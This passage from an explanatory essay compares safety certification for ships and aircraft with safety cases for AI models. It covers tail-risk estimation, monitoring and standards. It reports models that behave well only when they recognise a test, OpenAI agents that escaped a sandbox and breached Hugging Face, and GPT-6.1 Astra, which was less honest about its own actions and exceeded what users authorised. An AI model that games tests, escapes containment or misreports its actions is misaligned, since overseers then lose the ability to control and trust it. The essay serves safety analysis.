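The error for misaligned choices is very small partly because the probabilities were already high. The error rose to 0.19 on questions where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned option more likely than the alternative.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for useful instructions in any wording. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

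All these tests extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but nobody can easily check it at that scale. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt.

### What later work added

Estimating the small probability that a prompt elicits a harmful answer takes thousands of sampled answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces that number with importance sampling. The method alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often, and uses this version as the proposal distribution. The resulting estimates showed how sensitive a model was to changes in its input and helped predict deployment risks.

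Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied subset simulation to prompts. Their program draws a list of random numbers and converts it into a prompt, using a second language model's vocabulary. The simulation varies these numbers instead of the words. The researchers studied very long answers and endless repetition, which waste computing power, in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method found severe cases and estimated their probability with as few as 200 evaluations.

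The estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts as well as with the model, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use. Researchers can use them to compare models under one fixed distribution, but they have the same weakness as a capsizing probability computed from the wrong wave records. OpenAI's method of simulating deployment-like conversations is more realistic, but Eshra and colleagues note that it loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

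### Where a language model differs from a ship

Naval architects know the physics of a rolling hull well enough to calculate its response to a new wave, but no comparable equations predict a language model's answer to a new request. The uses of a general-purpose model are also harder to describe than the sea. Wave records give a nominal distribution for a stretch of coast, but last year's queries may not help much in predicting what people will ask once a model can do something new.

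Unlike waves hitting a boat, some users of a model deliberately search for its weak points. Suppose one wording gets past the safeguards and appears once in 10 million ordinary queries. At a billion queries a day, it is used 100 times a day. If someone publishes the wording and 50,000 people try it the next day, its use rises about 500-fold without any change to the model. A failure rate measured before publication would have been correct at the time but would now understate the risk.

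A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. If it passes 3,000 tests without a failure, only 300 of them are informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Testers usually can't tell which tests the model recognised, so OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers measure test recognition.

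Testing a capable AI model can itself be dangerous because the model can escape the test environment, which a scale model in a towing tank can't do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The reply from engineering history

Engineers also began by certifying machines they understood poorly. The airliner target of 10<sup>−9</sup> and Britain's offshore safety cases both grew out of accidents. On this view, AI developers should start with imperfect safety cases and improve them after each investigated failure, rather than wait for a theory of neural networks. Authorities are already finding ways to assess learned controllers without such a theory.

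AI developers have started to learn from failures in this way. OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face attack with its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. According to Business Today, that was more than 30 hours before the breach. But the system's developers knew about this attack when they built it, so the replay is weaker evidence than detecting a new attack would be. In the September incident, which was new, the system flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes.

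A Gripen crashed in 1993 even though engineers had revised its software after the first crash. Learning from accidents works best when each one does limited damage and the next machine resembles the last. A frontier model may meet neither condition, because its worst failures could do far more damage than a shipwreck and its successor may fail in new ways. OpenAI similarly cites new complexity at each level of capability as a reason for its caution about safety cases.

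### Which practices need a substitute

Re-approval after change still applies despite these differences, and may matter more for models than for ships. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about its own actions than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. The company cancelled the release. Under a rule that let minor versions inherit the approval of earlier ones, these problems could have gone unnoticed.

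Incident investigation also carries over, since it depends more on good records than on physics. It will have outside support from SB 315, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The boat testers' practice of gradually widening trials carries over too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it checked the model's behaviour and the safeguards in smaller runs.

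Independent assessment carries over to general-purpose AI if the assessors have enough access and a standard to assess against. In June 2026 the US government was restricting some releases, but according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, nobody knew what a developer had to show to get permission. OpenAI has since called for standards with shared definitions of good evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. OpenAI plans to set up a standards body with Google and Anthropic by early 2027. In aviation, industry groups also write standards, but an authority decides whether to accept them.

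Developers of general-purpose AI can't list every task, so they can't fully state a domain of use. They can instead limit which tools, networks and data a model may reach, and test those limits. Because sandboxes have failed, they also need monitoring that doesn't depend on the sandbox. A sample of past queries can't fully replace the nominal distribution, so developers should also search deliberately for failures and keep measuring after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live use, which would show a rising risk before the unwanted behaviour became common.

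A safety case for general-purpose AI can keep the structure used in engineering certification, but its conclusion has to be weaker. If the evidence is a forecast from 1,000 queries, the safety case should include the assumptions that queries in deployment will be similar and that the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

Numerical failure targets are the hardest practice to transfer, and developers are replacing them with capability thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest proposal would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set threshold. The threshold would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements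 from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds.
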